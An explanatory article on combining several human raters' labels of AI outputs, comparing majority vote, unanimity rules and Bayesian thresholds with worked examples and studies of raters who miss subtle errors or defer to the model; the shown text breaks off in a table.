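# Combining several human raters' judgements of AI outputs when most raters miss subtle errors

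## Rater labels and the errors that raters miss

Developers of AI systems often ask several human raters to judge the same output, then combine their judgements into one label used to train or test the system. The procedure for combining the judgements is called an *aggregation rule*, and the best-known example is majority vote. When only a minority of raters notice a subtle error, the aggregation rule determines whether the label records the error or marks the output as sound.

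### Human judgement in training and testing

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, starts out by learning to predict text from a very large body of human writing. After that stage it tends to reproduce whatever patterns the writing contained, including harmful and biased ones, so developers go on to adjust it with human judgements. The dominant method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides into four steps:

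1. Raters rank different outputs by some criterion, for example how harmful they are.
2. Where several raters ranked the same output, the developer aggregates their rankings.
3. The developer uses the rankings to build a *reward model*, a second model that can give a score to any output.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that it produces high-scoring outputs more often.

Raters commonly compare outputs two at a time, producing a *preference label*, a record of which output a rater or group of raters judged better. These labels are used to train a reward model, whose scores are then used to train the language model. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, instead train the language model directly on the labels. Either way, the quality of an output affects this training only through the labels. If raters keep preferring answers with a hidden flaw, the reward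 model gives such answers high scores and the language model produces more of them.

Some training needs no raters, because a program can check answers to math problems or run code. For work that no program can check, *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes preferences and rubrics (lists of criteria for scoring an answer) as the two dominant forms of feedback.

Testing depends on people too, because a developer who wants to know how often a system makes mistakes needs a set of outputs that someone has labelled reliably. Anthropic engages outside workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), according to the system card for its Claude Opus 4.8 model, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a website that records companies' policies. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues find human judgement at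 every stage of the process, from choosing the training data to overseeing a system while it works. AI models can also act as raters, but they have not replaced people. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data although they had the strongest models.

### Why several people rate one item

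One rater may be tired or not know the subject, so a second and third opinion offer some protection. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had 475 people check the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Single ratings were right 75.1% of the time, while a majority vote over each sentence's ratings (about 5.5 on average) was right 80.6% of the time. Multiple ratings also let a developer measure how much raters agree, which many projects treat as a sign of quality.

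The developer then has several verdicts where the next step usually calls for one value. That value may be a yes or a no, or, as Coyne notes, a number such as the percentage of raters who answered yes. Projects differ a good deal in how they get there:

- Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters and took the most common answer among three raters as the answer of the group. They had picked tasks on which both people and models make mistakes, and without AI help the groups were right on 62.5% of items.
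- *MemTrace* (2026), a study of failures in the memory systems of AI models, used majority vote among three annotators who had worked separately. Where the vote settled nothing, the annotators talked the case through until they agreed.
- *JuICE* (2026), a test set of cultural and linguistic errors in AI answers, includes an error only if every human validator agrees that it is one.
- Wang and colleagues collected three to five preference scores for each pair of answers, kept the three scores that lay closest together and averaged them.

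The choice among these rules can determine whether an error is recorded. Suppose that three people check a passage and one of them reports an error. A majority vote counts the passage as sound, and a rule that requires all three to agree also leaves the error out of the record. A rule that rejects a passage on any single report records the error. The procedure of Wang and colleagues protects the data against careless raters, but if one rater in five spots a serious flaw and scores the pair accordingly, the procedure may well discard that score as an outlier.

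### Detection rates and a worked example

A *flag* is a rater's statement that an output contains an error. A rater who does not flag an output approves it. The *detection rate*, *s*, is the probability that a rater flags an output that contains an error. The *false-flag rate*, *f*, is the probability that a rater flags an output that contains no error. The *share of erroneous outputs*, *b*, is the proportion of outputs under review that contain an error.

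To estimate *s* and *f*, a developer can mix in *gold items*, items whose correct label is already known, and count how often raters flag them. This works less well for subtle errors than for obvious ones, because gold items can include only errors that somebody has found, not those that everybody misses.

Suppose 20% of outputs contain an error (*b* = 0.2) and three raters judge every output. Each rater flags an erroneous output with probability 0.3 and a sound one with probability 0.05. These are invented round numbers. Over 1,000 outputs, one rater's verdicts are on average as follows.

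| | Rater flags | Rater approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output contains an error | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Output is sound | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The rater is right about the 60 erroneous outputs that draw a flag and about the 760 sound ones that do not. In symbols,

accuracy = *b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *f*) = 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.82.

So the rater is right on 82% of outputs but misses 70% of the errors. This is possible because sound outputs outnumber erroneous ones by four to one, so the rater's performance on sound outputs dominates the average. A person who approved everything without reading it would be right on 80%. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to *s*, the share of errors the rater catches.

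The rater's approval is also weak evidence that an output is correct. Of the 900 approved outputs, 140 (about 16%) contain an error, compared with 20% of all outputs. A flag is more informative, because 60 of the 100 flagged outputs contain an error.

Real annotation projects often show this combination of few false alarms and many misses. Researchers usually report it as precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of errors that raters flag, also called the detection rate). In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators marked what each of more than 10,000 pieces of text revealed about its writer, such as being a vegetarian. Precision was above 0.9 for eight of the nine labels, but recall was often around 0.5. The gap can be even wider when raters look for a factual error in a long and mostly correct answer. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) found that single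 annotators of medical chatbot answers caught only about 21% of the errors that medical experts later confirmed.

A detection rate of 0.3 is thus within the range that researchers have observed, but it is not universal. When Shi and colleagues showed people detailed plans for an AI agent, some of them unsafe, groups of three without AI help judged 89.7% of the unsafe plans correctly. An unsafe plan may be easier to recognise than one wrong phrase in a page of accurate text. The value of *s* depends on the raters and the kind of error, so a developer cannot assume that a value measured on one task applies to another.

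### Three causes of disagreement

When two raters approve an output and one flags it, at least three different things may have happened.

One rater may catch an error that the others miss. Suppose three raters judge a long answer about a medicine, and the answer gives a daily dose ten times too high. One rater, who knows the medicine or looks up the dose, correctly flags the answer. The other two find the dose plausible and don't flag it.

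Alternatively, the two raters who approved the dose may be right, and the third may have misread the units, misunderstood the instructions or pressed the wrong button.

Raters may also disagree because they want different things. One may prefer a short answer and another a thorough one, without either being mistaken. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traces many disagreements in preference data to matters such as format, personal taste and how a model declines a request.

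Other ways of classifying disagreement do not always separate these cases. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise, which comes from lapses of attention, unclear guidelines and plain mistakes, from signal, which comes from raters' own beliefs and experience. This distinction helps in deciding whether a disagreement deserves study, but it counts both the overlooked overdose and the misread units as noise, since both are lapses. A developer choosing an aggregation rule needs to tell them apart, because the overdose case calls for a rule that gives the minority more weight, while the misread units call for one that lets the majority outvote it. Cecil and Freedman list missed information, wrong labels and real disagreement separately, but they acknowledge that their method cannot tell simple mistakes from true disagreement.

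Vote counts alone cannot distinguish a correct lone flag from a mistaken one. In the worked example, if the three raters judge independently, an erroneous output draws exactly one flag with probability 3 × 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.441, and a sound output does so with probability 3 × 0.05 × 0.95² ≈ 0.135. Among 1,000 outputs, that makes about 88 erroneous ones where one rater caught an error that the other two missed, and about 108 sound ones that one rater flagged by mistake. A rule that only counts flags has to give all 196 outputs the same label, so it will mislabel at least about 88 of them.

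*Beyond Consensus* (2026) also distinguishes random variation from systematic variation, and the difference affects how much extra raters can help. An extra rater may catch an error that the others missed through a lapse of attention, but if they missed it because they lacked the knowledge to spot it, more raters with the same knowledge will mostly miss it too.

### The UK AI Security Institute's statement of the problem

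Errors that raters miss pose a narrower problem than differences in taste, which raise questions about whose wishes a system should follow. The clearest general statement of this narrower problem is in *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. In the agenda's setting, a model produces text, code or actions. One or more human raters express preferences about these outputs and may state how confident they are. Other AI systems may advise the raters. Developers then use the preferences to train the model. The problem is how to arrive at a model whose outputs are "ultimately good rather than bad", given the raters' limitations.

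This section assumes that outputs have a quality that could in principle be known, even if nobody can see it at the time of rating. For example, code either runs or fails, and an action may later have plainly good or bad consequences. Without this assumption, it would make no sense to call a minority of raters correct. The truth may still be too hard to find out in practice. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that errors will go undetected in "fuzzy" research tasks, which have no clear criteria for evaluation and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. For such tasks, a developer has few gold items and can hardly measure *s*.

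The second assumption is that the model knows more about the task than its raters and any AI advisers do. Under this assumption, carelessness is not the only reason raters miss errors. Voudouris and colleagues identify five bottlenecks in human supervision, of which limited attention and limited expertise bear most directly on missed errors. Better pay, shorter shifts or more time per item might ease limited attention, but they would help much less when a rater doesn't know enough to tell whether a piece of code works, even after hours of study.

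AISI treats the whole as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that asks which rules will lead people's separate choices to a good collective result. It puts eight questions to researchers, and three of them concern the way in which judgements from several people come together:

- **Weighting by confidence.** Does training improve if confident judgements count for more? A developer could discount the particular choices about which a rater felt unsure, or discount raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy.
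- **Pooling raters.** Does it help to combine the judgements of several people, perhaps after weighting them by confidence, so as to draw on the "wisdom of the crowds"?
- **Discussion before rating.** Does it help if raters can talk an output over before they give their verdicts? AISI notes that discussion can have outsize effects on the accuracy of a group.

The remaining five questions are about giving raters time to reflect, about surface signs that an expert source deserves trust, about letting raters question the model, about help from weaker AI systems, and about having one copy of the model point out flaws in another's arguments. If such measures work, they would do so by raising each rater's detection rate, whatever rule the developer then uses to combine the judgements.

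All of these were open questions when AISI posed them. The Alignment Project, an international fund of over £15 million, published the same list as a research area it wanted to support. None of the three remedies for groups is certain to help the one rater who noticed the wrong dose. Weighting by confidence helps only if that rater is surer than the two who approved, and people who have overlooked an error have no reason to feel unsure. Pooling more raters brings in more people who might see the error, but also more who will approve the answer. Discussion helps if the rater can get the others to see the error.

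## Majority rule and the conditions under which it works

Majority rule gives an output the label that more than half of its raters chose. The rule takes little effort to apply and is easy to explain, and on a panel of three or more, no careless rater can decide a label alone. The French mathematician and philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet published a mathematical argument for it in 1785. However, raters looking for subtle errors may not meet the argument's premises, and a vote can then miss more errors than a single rater would.

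### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose an odd number of people, *n*, vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each person votes correctly with the same probability *p*. The votes are independent, so knowing whether one person was right gives no information about whether another was.

The majority is right if at least (*n* + 1)/2 of the voters are right. For any particular set of *k* voters, the probability that they are right and all the others wrong is *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. There are C(*n*, *k*) ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*, so the probability of a correct majority is

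P(majority correct) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where the sum runs over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 up to *n*. For three voters this comes to *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), or 3*p*² − 2*p*³. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 64.8% of the time.

Condorcet's jury theorem says that if *n* raters judge independently and each is correct with probability *p* above one half, the probability that the majority is correct rises as *n* grows and approaches 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. Over many tosses, the share of correct votes settles near *p*, so if *p* is above one half, more than half of the votes end up correct.

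If *p* is below one half, the share of correct votes still settles near *p* as the number of voters grows, so most votes are wrong.

| Each voter is right | 1 voter | 3 voters | 11 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 60% | 64.8% | 75.3% | 98% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% of the time | 40% | 35.2% | 24.7% | 2% |

The first and last rows mirror each other because the majority is exactly as likely to be wrong at *p* = 0.4 as it is to be right at *p* = 0.6. Adding voters therefore makes the majority more accurate when *p* is above one half and less accurate when it is below.

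### A correct answer has to exist

In the handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann call the existence of an objectively correct alternative the main metaphysical assumption behind theorems of this kind. The tenfold overdose example satisfies this assumption. When raters differ in taste, there may be no correct answer, and then a vote only measures which answer is more popular.

Many rating tasks have a correct answer only if the instructions settle how much each kind of fault should count. For example, a rater comparing two answers may find a factual slip in one and clumsy writing in the other. A yes-or-no question about whether an output contains an error fits Condorcet's jury theorem much better, and the rest of this section keeps to that case.

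### More often right than wrong, on both kinds of output

In the worked example, each rater is right on 82% of outputs, well above one half. The formula for three voters with *p* = 0.82 gives a majority accuracy of 91.4%, but the true figure is 83.7%.

To get the true figure, one has to treat erroneous and sound outputs separately. A rater is right about an erroneous output with probability 0.3, so a majority of three is right about it with probability 3 × 0.3² − 2 × 0.3³ = 0.216. A rater is right about a sound output with probability 0.95, and the majority with probability 3 × 0.95² − 2 × 0.95³ ≈ 0.993. Since 20% of outputs contain an error,

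accuracy = 0.2 × 0.216 + 0.8 × 0.993 ≈ 0.837.

The shortcut with 0.82 goes wrong because the three raters judge the same output. If one of them is right, the output is probably sound, so the others are probably right too. In the example, a second rater is right 90% of the time when the first is right, but only 44% of the time when the first is wrong. Their successes across the batch are therefore far from independent, even though no rater influences another.

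Theorists address this by stating the premises separately for each state of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the stricter premise with a court in which each judge must be more likely right than wrong both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent. For raters, this means a detection rate *s* above one half and a false-flag rate *f* below one half. The raters in the example meet this condition on sound outputs but not on erroneous ones. Their 82% average hides this because most of the outputs are sound.

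More raters make the problem worse:

| Raters | Erroneous outputs flagged by majority | Sound outputs flagged by majority | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 5.0% | 82.0% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 0.7% | 83.7% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 0.1% | 83.2% |
| 11 | 7.8% | under 0.1% | 81.6% |
| 21 | 2.6% | under 0.1% | 80.5% |

Detection falls with each increase in panel size. Accuracy rises at first because voting removes false flags, then declines towards 80%, the accuracy of approving everything. A panel of eleven is slightly less accurate than one rater and misses more than nine in ten errors. A developer who looked only at accuracy would see a small gain from hiring a second and third rater, and might wrongly conclude that voting catches more errors.

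In a batch of 1,000 outputs, a majority vote of three raters catches about 43 errors, against 60 for one rater, and wrongly flags about 6 sound outputs, against 40. The vote therefore misses 17 more errors but wrongly flags 34 fewer sound outputs, and accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally. Whether this is a good trade depends on what the labels are for, and it is a bad one if they are meant for finding errors.

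The improvement in accuracy also depends on errors being fairly rare. With these detection and false-flag rates, a majority of three raters is more accurate than one rater only when fewer than about 34% of outputs contain an error. In a harder batch, where half the outputs contained an error, voting would reduce both detection and accuracy.

A majority vote of three raters makes flags more trustworthy but approvals slightly less so. About 88% of the outputs that the majority flags contain an error, compared with 60% of those that a single rater flags. Among approved outputs, 16.5% contain an error when the majority approves, compared with 15.6% when a single rater does.

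### Tasks on which majority rule helps

Majority rule can still work where most raters usually notice the errors. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) measured its benefit on a demanding technical task. Three experts judged whether each of three AI systems that write software had met each of 365 requirements across 55 development tasks. The experts first worked alone, which took 58 hours in all, and then spent another 28.5 hours debating their verdicts until they agreed. The researchers used the agreed verdicts as the standard of correctness.

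Individual experts matched the agreed verdicts 84.9% to 89.3% of the time on average, depending on which system they were judging. A simple majority of their original verdicts matched 94.0% to 95.1% of the time. The gain was largest where one expert was weak. On the system GPT-Pilot, the least accurate expert was wrong on 23.8% of requirements, while the majority was wrong on 6.0%.

The three experts' error rates on GPT-Pilot were 9.0%, 12.6% and 23.8%. If their mistakes were independent, as in Condorcet's ideal, at least two of them would be wrong on the same requirement about 5.7% of the time, close to the 6.0% that Zhuge and colleagues observed. For another system, MetaGPT, independence would give a majority error rate of 2.9%, but the observed rate was 4.9%.

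These figures probably overstate the accuracy of the majority vote, because the same three experts also set the standard of correctness. When two of them already agreed, the discussion was likely to settle on their view. More seriously, if all three overlooked a bug, nobody had a reason to raise it in the debate, so the agreed verdict would be wrong and the error would not show up in the figures. Zhuge and colleagues acknowledge that some error probably survived the debate. Their study is good evidence that a majority vote removes individual slips, but it provides little evidence about errors that everyone misses.

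They also warn that agreement rates can mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other. One automatic judge agreed with the experts on 84% of MetaGPT's requirements mainly by answering no, because MetaGPT met so few of them. Overall accuracy in the worked example misleads for the same reason.

Outside evidence suggests that majority votes are usually less accurate than they would be if raters made their errors independently. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, which measured accuracy against a standard separate from the raters, the majority was right 80.6% of the time, whereas a majority of five independent raters with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 90% of the time.

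### Independence and shared blind spots

Independence requires more than having raters work alone without seeing one another's verdicts, though developers often assume this is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes votes that do not influence each other from votes that are statistically independent. Two people who never meet can still make the same mistake, perhaps because they saw the same misleading evidence, learned the same method or sat in the same hot and noisy room. Raters on one project typically read the same guidelines and come from the same labour pool, and they all judge the same fluent, confident answer.

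Treating erroneous and sound outputs separately, as above, removes only the most obvious of these common causes. Raters also succeed and fail together because some errors are much easier to notice than others. A *shared blind spot* is a kind of error that the same raters, or all raters, tend to miss together.

Suppose half of all errors are noticeable, and each rater flags any one of them with probability 0.55. The other half are well hidden, and each rater flags any one of them with probability 0.05. The average detection rate is still 0.3. If ten raters check every output, how often does at least one of them notice an error?

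- If all errors are equally noticeable, all ten raters miss a given error with probability 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028. At least one notices it about 97% of the time.
- If the errors come in two kinds, all ten raters miss a noticeable one with probability 0.45¹⁰ ≈ 0.0003 and a hidden one with probability 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599. The average is about 0.30, so at least one rater notices an error only about 70% of the time.

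Almost all of the missing 30% are hidden errors, and adding raters does little to catch them. Twenty raters would raise the figure to 82%, and it would take about 56 to reach the 97% that ten could reach if all errors were equally noticeable. This limits every aggregation rule that works from flags, even rules much more sensitive than majority vote, because they cannot detect an error that nobody flagged.

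A majority of three raters flags 57.5% of the noticeable errors and 0.7% of the hidden ones. The average is 29.1%, compared with 21.6% if all errors were equally noticeable. With eleven raters, the majority catches 31.7% of errors, compared with 7.8% in the earlier table. Positive correlation between raters usually makes a majority vote less accurate, but here it concentrates correct flags on the same outputs, where there are enough of them to form a majority.

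However, a small drop in detection rates can erase this gain. As the panel grows, majority rule records nearly every error that more than half of the raters would notice, and almost none of the rest. If the easier half of the errors had a detection rate of 0.45 instead of 0.55, a large panel would miss nearly all of that half, along with the hidden errors it misses in either case. The average detection rate is therefore not enough to predict how well majority rule will work. A developer also needs to know how many errors more than half of the raters would notice.

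Gold items offer a rough test of whether raters share blind spots. If raters work independently and each flags 30% of errors, two raters will both flag a given error 9% of the time (0.3²) when every error is equally noticeable. If instead each rater flags half the errors 55% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, both will flag the same error about 15% of the time (the average of 0.55² and 0.05²). If the joint rate is well above the square of the single rate, raters probably share blind spots. Gold items probably under-represent hidden errors, though, which affects any test that uses them.

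This example illustrates a general problem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a fundamental tension between independence and competence. Each premise is plausible for some way of dividing up the cases, but the two are hardly ever plausible for the same one. Independence is plausible within narrow classes of cases, such as hidden errors alone, where no important common influence on the raters remains. But in some of these classes, people are usually wrong. Competence is more plausible across broad classes, but those reintroduce the common causes that make raters' judgements dependent.

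A weaker assumption partly addresses this difficulty. Raters can usually be wrong about some kinds of case, provided that cases where their chance of being right is above one half by any given amount are at least as common as cases where it is below one half by the same amount. Hidden errors with a detection rate of 0.05 would then need to be balanced by errors that are at least as common and have a detection rate of 0.95. The example has no such balancing errors, and it would be optimistic to expect them where errors are subtle.

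### Deference to the model as a cause of shared misses

One common cause of error is inherent in rating AI outputs. Raters usually know that the system is right most of the time, and often that it is more reliable on the subject than they are. If they trust it whenever they are unsure, their mistakes will fall on the same outputs, those where the model is wrong and its error is hard to see.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues examined this possibility in *Confirmation bias* (2025) and published a shorter, peer-reviewed version under the same title in 2026. They began with transcripts from an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who consulted a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. That looked like evidence that people can examine a model's claims critically. But on a test of factual knowledge, people who ended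 with a correct answer averaged 4.5 messages with the model, compared with 5.6 for those who ended with a wrong one. Accuracy was highest among those who sent no messages.

Participants would produce this pattern if they simply answered the questions they knew and otherwise accepted the model's answer. Long conversations may also just indicate hard questions, so the evidence is only suggestive. Recchia and colleagues found no such relationship on a second test, about long stories that participants did not have time to read in full.

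The strategy is sensible for someone who wants to answer as many questions correctly as possible, but it is a poor way to check a model because it catches only the errors that the person could have corrected unaided. If a rater who follows it can spot the error in 30% of erroneous outputs and approves whenever in doubt, the detection rate is 0.3 and there are few false flags, much as in the worked example. As models come to know more, raters will probably be able to correct a smaller share of the models' errors unaided, which would lower the detection rate.

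#### Talking to the model

In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people online and gave each four questions with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered each question, discussed it with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, and could then revise their answer. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's answer was right on exactly three of the four. Half of the participants also read arguments that the model had written for both possible answers.

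Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better to copy its answers. Their accuracy on the questions the model got wrong matters more for a majority vote. They answered 72 of those 192 questions correctly, or 37.5%. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model supported the right answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers tested it beforehand.

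By those figures, participants' accuracy was above one half where the model was right (about 82%) and below one half where it was wrong (37.5%). If votes were independent within each group of questions, a majority vote of three participants would be right about 77% of the time overall, up from 71% for individuals. On the questions where the model was wrong, accuracy would fall from 37.5% to about 32%. Recchia and colleagues did not pool the answers, so this is only an illustration, but it shows the same pattern as the worked example, using measured rates.

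Reading the arguments for both sides made no significant difference to participants' overall accuracy. When the model was wrong, however, participants who had read them moved less towards its answer and were more often right. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating, but it suggests that a developer may gain more by changing what raters see before they vote than by adding raters.

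#### Twenty minutes of research

People in the first experiment could check the model only by talking to it, whereas those in the second could do online research. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who worked through 48 questions over several weeks. GPT-4 had answered 75% of the questions correctly, and participants knew that its answers were usually but not always right. They estimated the probability of each option three times: before seeing GPT-4's answer, after seeing it, and after about 20 minutes of research without AI tools. Half of them also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

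Participants' research made them more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was of some use. The effect persisted in a second wave of participants, whom the researchers paid bonuses for correct answers. Final accuracy was 74% in the group with only the model's answer and 73% in the group with the extra questions, which was not a significant difference.

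Participants' explanations partly show how this happens. Several searched for something that contradicted the model, found nothing and took that as support. One described having "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". A person without legal or surgical training will probably find no contradiction whether the answer is right or wrong, so finding none should hardly have raised anyone's confidence. The lists of questions did not solve this. Specialists reviewed the lists for the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong and judged that only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

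Recchia and colleagues interpret the rise in confidence as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. Their design does not fully isolate this bias, because some questions may have been hard enough to mislead even people who had never seen the model's answer. The only participants who had not seen it were a separate group of ten, whom the researchers had not assigned at random. The results also come from laypeople and older models, and the researchers caution that experts or better methods of assistance might do better.

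For majority voting, though, it matters less whether the cause is bias or plain difficulty, since either will make raters miss the same things. The statistical analysis suggests that they do, because whether participants were right depended more on the question than on the person. In log-odds, question difficulty had a standard deviation of 0.85, while participant ability had one of only 0.29. Some of the variation between questions presumably reflects whether GPT-4 had answered correctly, which the analysis did not account for separately.

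The ten people who worked without the model's answers were right 73% of the time on average, almost the same as everyone else, but their accuracy varied much more. The standard deviation was 12 percentage points, compared with 4 in the group that saw only the model's answer. The best two beat all 106 participants in the main experiment. If the ten also made their mistakes on different questions, a majority vote could correct more errors among them than among people who had all relied on the same source, though this benefit would not be visible in the average accuracy.

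#### How much copying a vote can tolerate

In *First Steps Towards Human-AI Ranking Aggregation*, Karge, Ferguson and colleagues model a group vote in which each person forms a judgement and then sees an AI's answer before voting. With some probability the person adopts the AI's answer; otherwise they keep their own. The guarantee that the vote will tend towards the truth holds only if the probability of copying is below Δ/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average margin by which people favour the correct option over any other before they see the AI's answer.

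With two options and people who are right 60% of the time, Δ is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and the limit is one sixth. When the AI is wrong, only people who keep their own judgement can be right, so if one in six copies the AI, the share of correct votes falls from 60% to 50%. If more people copy it, a large panel will nearly always be wrong when the AI is wrong.

Karge and colleagues' model uses no human data. It gives a worst-case floor for the group's chance of success, and the actual chance can be far higher. The floor drops even when the AI is always right, which they describe as a feature of the underlying bound and not a general truth about AI advice. The limit on copying is still informative about weak panels. People who are right 55% of the time, as participants in the GPT-3.5 experiment were before they consulted GPT-3.5, reach that limit when about 9% of them copy. Raters of AI outputs can't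 avoid seeing the AI's answer first, because it is what they have to judge.

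## Unanimity and the number of flags that should count

Under majority rule, a panel of three rejects an output only if at least two raters flag it. A developer can instead require just one flag, or all three. People call both of these settings "unanimity", although they have opposite effects.

### Two opposite rules

Under the *unanimous-approval rule*, a panel rejects an output if at least one rater flags it. Under the *unanimous-rejection rule*, a panel rejects an output only if every rater flags it.

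In the worked example, each of three raters flags an erroneous output with probability 0.3 and a sound one with probability 0.05. The probability that at least one rater flags an erroneous output is 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657, and the probability that all three do is 0.3³ = 0.027. For a sound output, these probabilities are 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.143 and 0.05³ = 0.000125.

| Rule | Flags needed to reject | Erroneous outputs rejected | Sound outputs rejected | Overall accuracy | Errors among accepted outputs |
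|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous approval | 1 | 65.7% | 14.3% | 81.7% | 9.1% |
| Majority | 2 | 21.6% | 0.7% | 83.7% | 16.5% |
| Unanimous rejection | 3 | 2.7% | 0.01% | 80.5% | 19.6% |

Requiring unanimous approval catches three times as many errors as majority rule. But out of 1,000 outputs, it also rejects about 114 sound ones, compared with 6 under majority rule, so its overall accuracy is lower.

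Counting an output as wrong only when every rater rejects it misses nearly every error, but about 98% of the outputs rejected this way are erroneous. This rule can suit a developer who wants a collection of errors they can be confident in and doesn't mind how many are missed. The JuICE test set of cultural and linguistic errors uses this rule.

Engineers face the same choice when they combine yes-or-no reports from several sensors. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) describes a "k-out-of-n" rule, which raises the alarm when at least *k* of *n* sensors report something. Unanimous approval corresponds to the OR rule (*k* = 1), and unanimous rejection to the AND rule (*k* = *n*). A developer has to choose *k*.

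### How much evidence a flag provides

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an output contains an error, given the raters' judgements. The calculation is simplest in odds, meaning the probability of an error divided by the probability of no error. Before any rater judges the output, the odds are *b*/(1 − *b*), or 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 in the example.

Each verdict then multiplies the odds by the probability of that verdict on an erroneous output, divided by its probability on a sound one. A flag multiplies them by *s*/*f*, and an approval by (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*). If *k* of *n* raters flag the output and they judge independently within each kind of output,

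odds of an error = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (*s*/*f*)ᵏ × ((1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

In the example, a flag multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.05 = 6, and an approval multiplies them by 0.7/0.95 ≈ 0.737.

| Flags out of three | Odds of an error | Probability of an error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 9% |
| 1 | 0.81 | 45% |
| 2 | 6.6 | 87% |
| 3 | 54 | 98% |

A flag is much stronger evidence than an approval because these raters approve most outputs, whether sound or flawed, but seldom flag a sound one. A flag multiplies the odds of an error by 6 and each approval multiplies them by 0.737, so one flag outweighs five approvals (6 × 0.737⁵ ≈ 1.3) but not six. If one of three raters flags an output, the probability that it contains an error rises from 20% to 45%, yet majority rule labels it sound.

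When raters differ in their detection and false-flag rates, the calculation uses separate factors for each rater. Engineers call this version the Chair–Varshney rule and usually take logarithms, which turns the multiplication into a weighted sum of votes.

### How costs set the threshold

Whether to reject an output with a 45% chance of an error depends on how much harm accepting an error does compared with rejecting a sound output. Let *c* be the first harm divided by the second. Rejecting does less harm on average when the odds of an error are above 1/*c*.

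With one flag out of three, the odds are 0.81, so a single flag justifies rejection if *c* is above 1/0.81, or about 1.23. Repeating this for each row of the previous table gives the best rule for every value of *c*.

| Cost of accepting an error, relative to rejecting a sound output | Best rule for the three raters |
|---|---|
| More than 10 times | Reject every output, even without a flag |
| 1.23 to 10 times | Reject on one flag (unanimous approval) |
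| 0.15 to 1.23 times | Reject on two flags (majority) |
| 0.019 to 0.15 times | Reject on three flags (unanimous rejection) |
| Less than 0.019 times | Accept every output |

If accepting an error counts as five units of harm and rejecting a sound output counts as one, the mistakes made under unanimous approval total about 457 units over 1,000 outputs, compared with 790 under majority rule. If the two mistakes are equally bad, majority rule is slightly better, at 163 units against 183. The top row of the table covers work for which these three raters are not good enough. An output that none of them flags still has a 9% chance of containing an error, and a developer who can't accept that risk needs better raters or more of them.

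Developers often can't estimate how much harm each kind of mistake does. They can instead use the Neyman–Pearson approach from signal detection, which caps the rate of one kind of mistake and minimises the other. For example, a developer who can tolerate rejecting at most 5% of sound outputs can't require unanimous approval from these three raters, because that would reject 14.3% of sound outputs. The lowest threshold that stays within the limit is two flags.

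### When majority rule is the right choice

Majority rule is exactly right for any odd number of raters when two conditions hold. First, a flag and an approval must carry equal weight, which happens when *s* = 1 − *f*, as with raters who catch 80% of errors and wrongly flag 20% of sound outputs. Second, the rarity of errors must exactly offset the greater harm of missing one. Then only the difference between the number of flags and approvals matters, and the larger group should decide.

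Majority rule can also be the best rule when these conditions fail, because a small panel has few possible thresholds. With three raters like those in the example, and if missed errors and false alarms are equally bad, requiring two flags works best when between 3.6% and 23.5% of outputs contain an error. The example's rate of 20% is near the top of that range.

This changes as the panel grows. The next table gives the most accurate threshold for larger panels, with the example's rates and equal costs.

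| Raters | Flags needed to reject | Erroneous outputs rejected | Sound outputs rejected | Accuracy | Accuracy of majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 21.6% | 0.7% | 83.7% | 83.7% |
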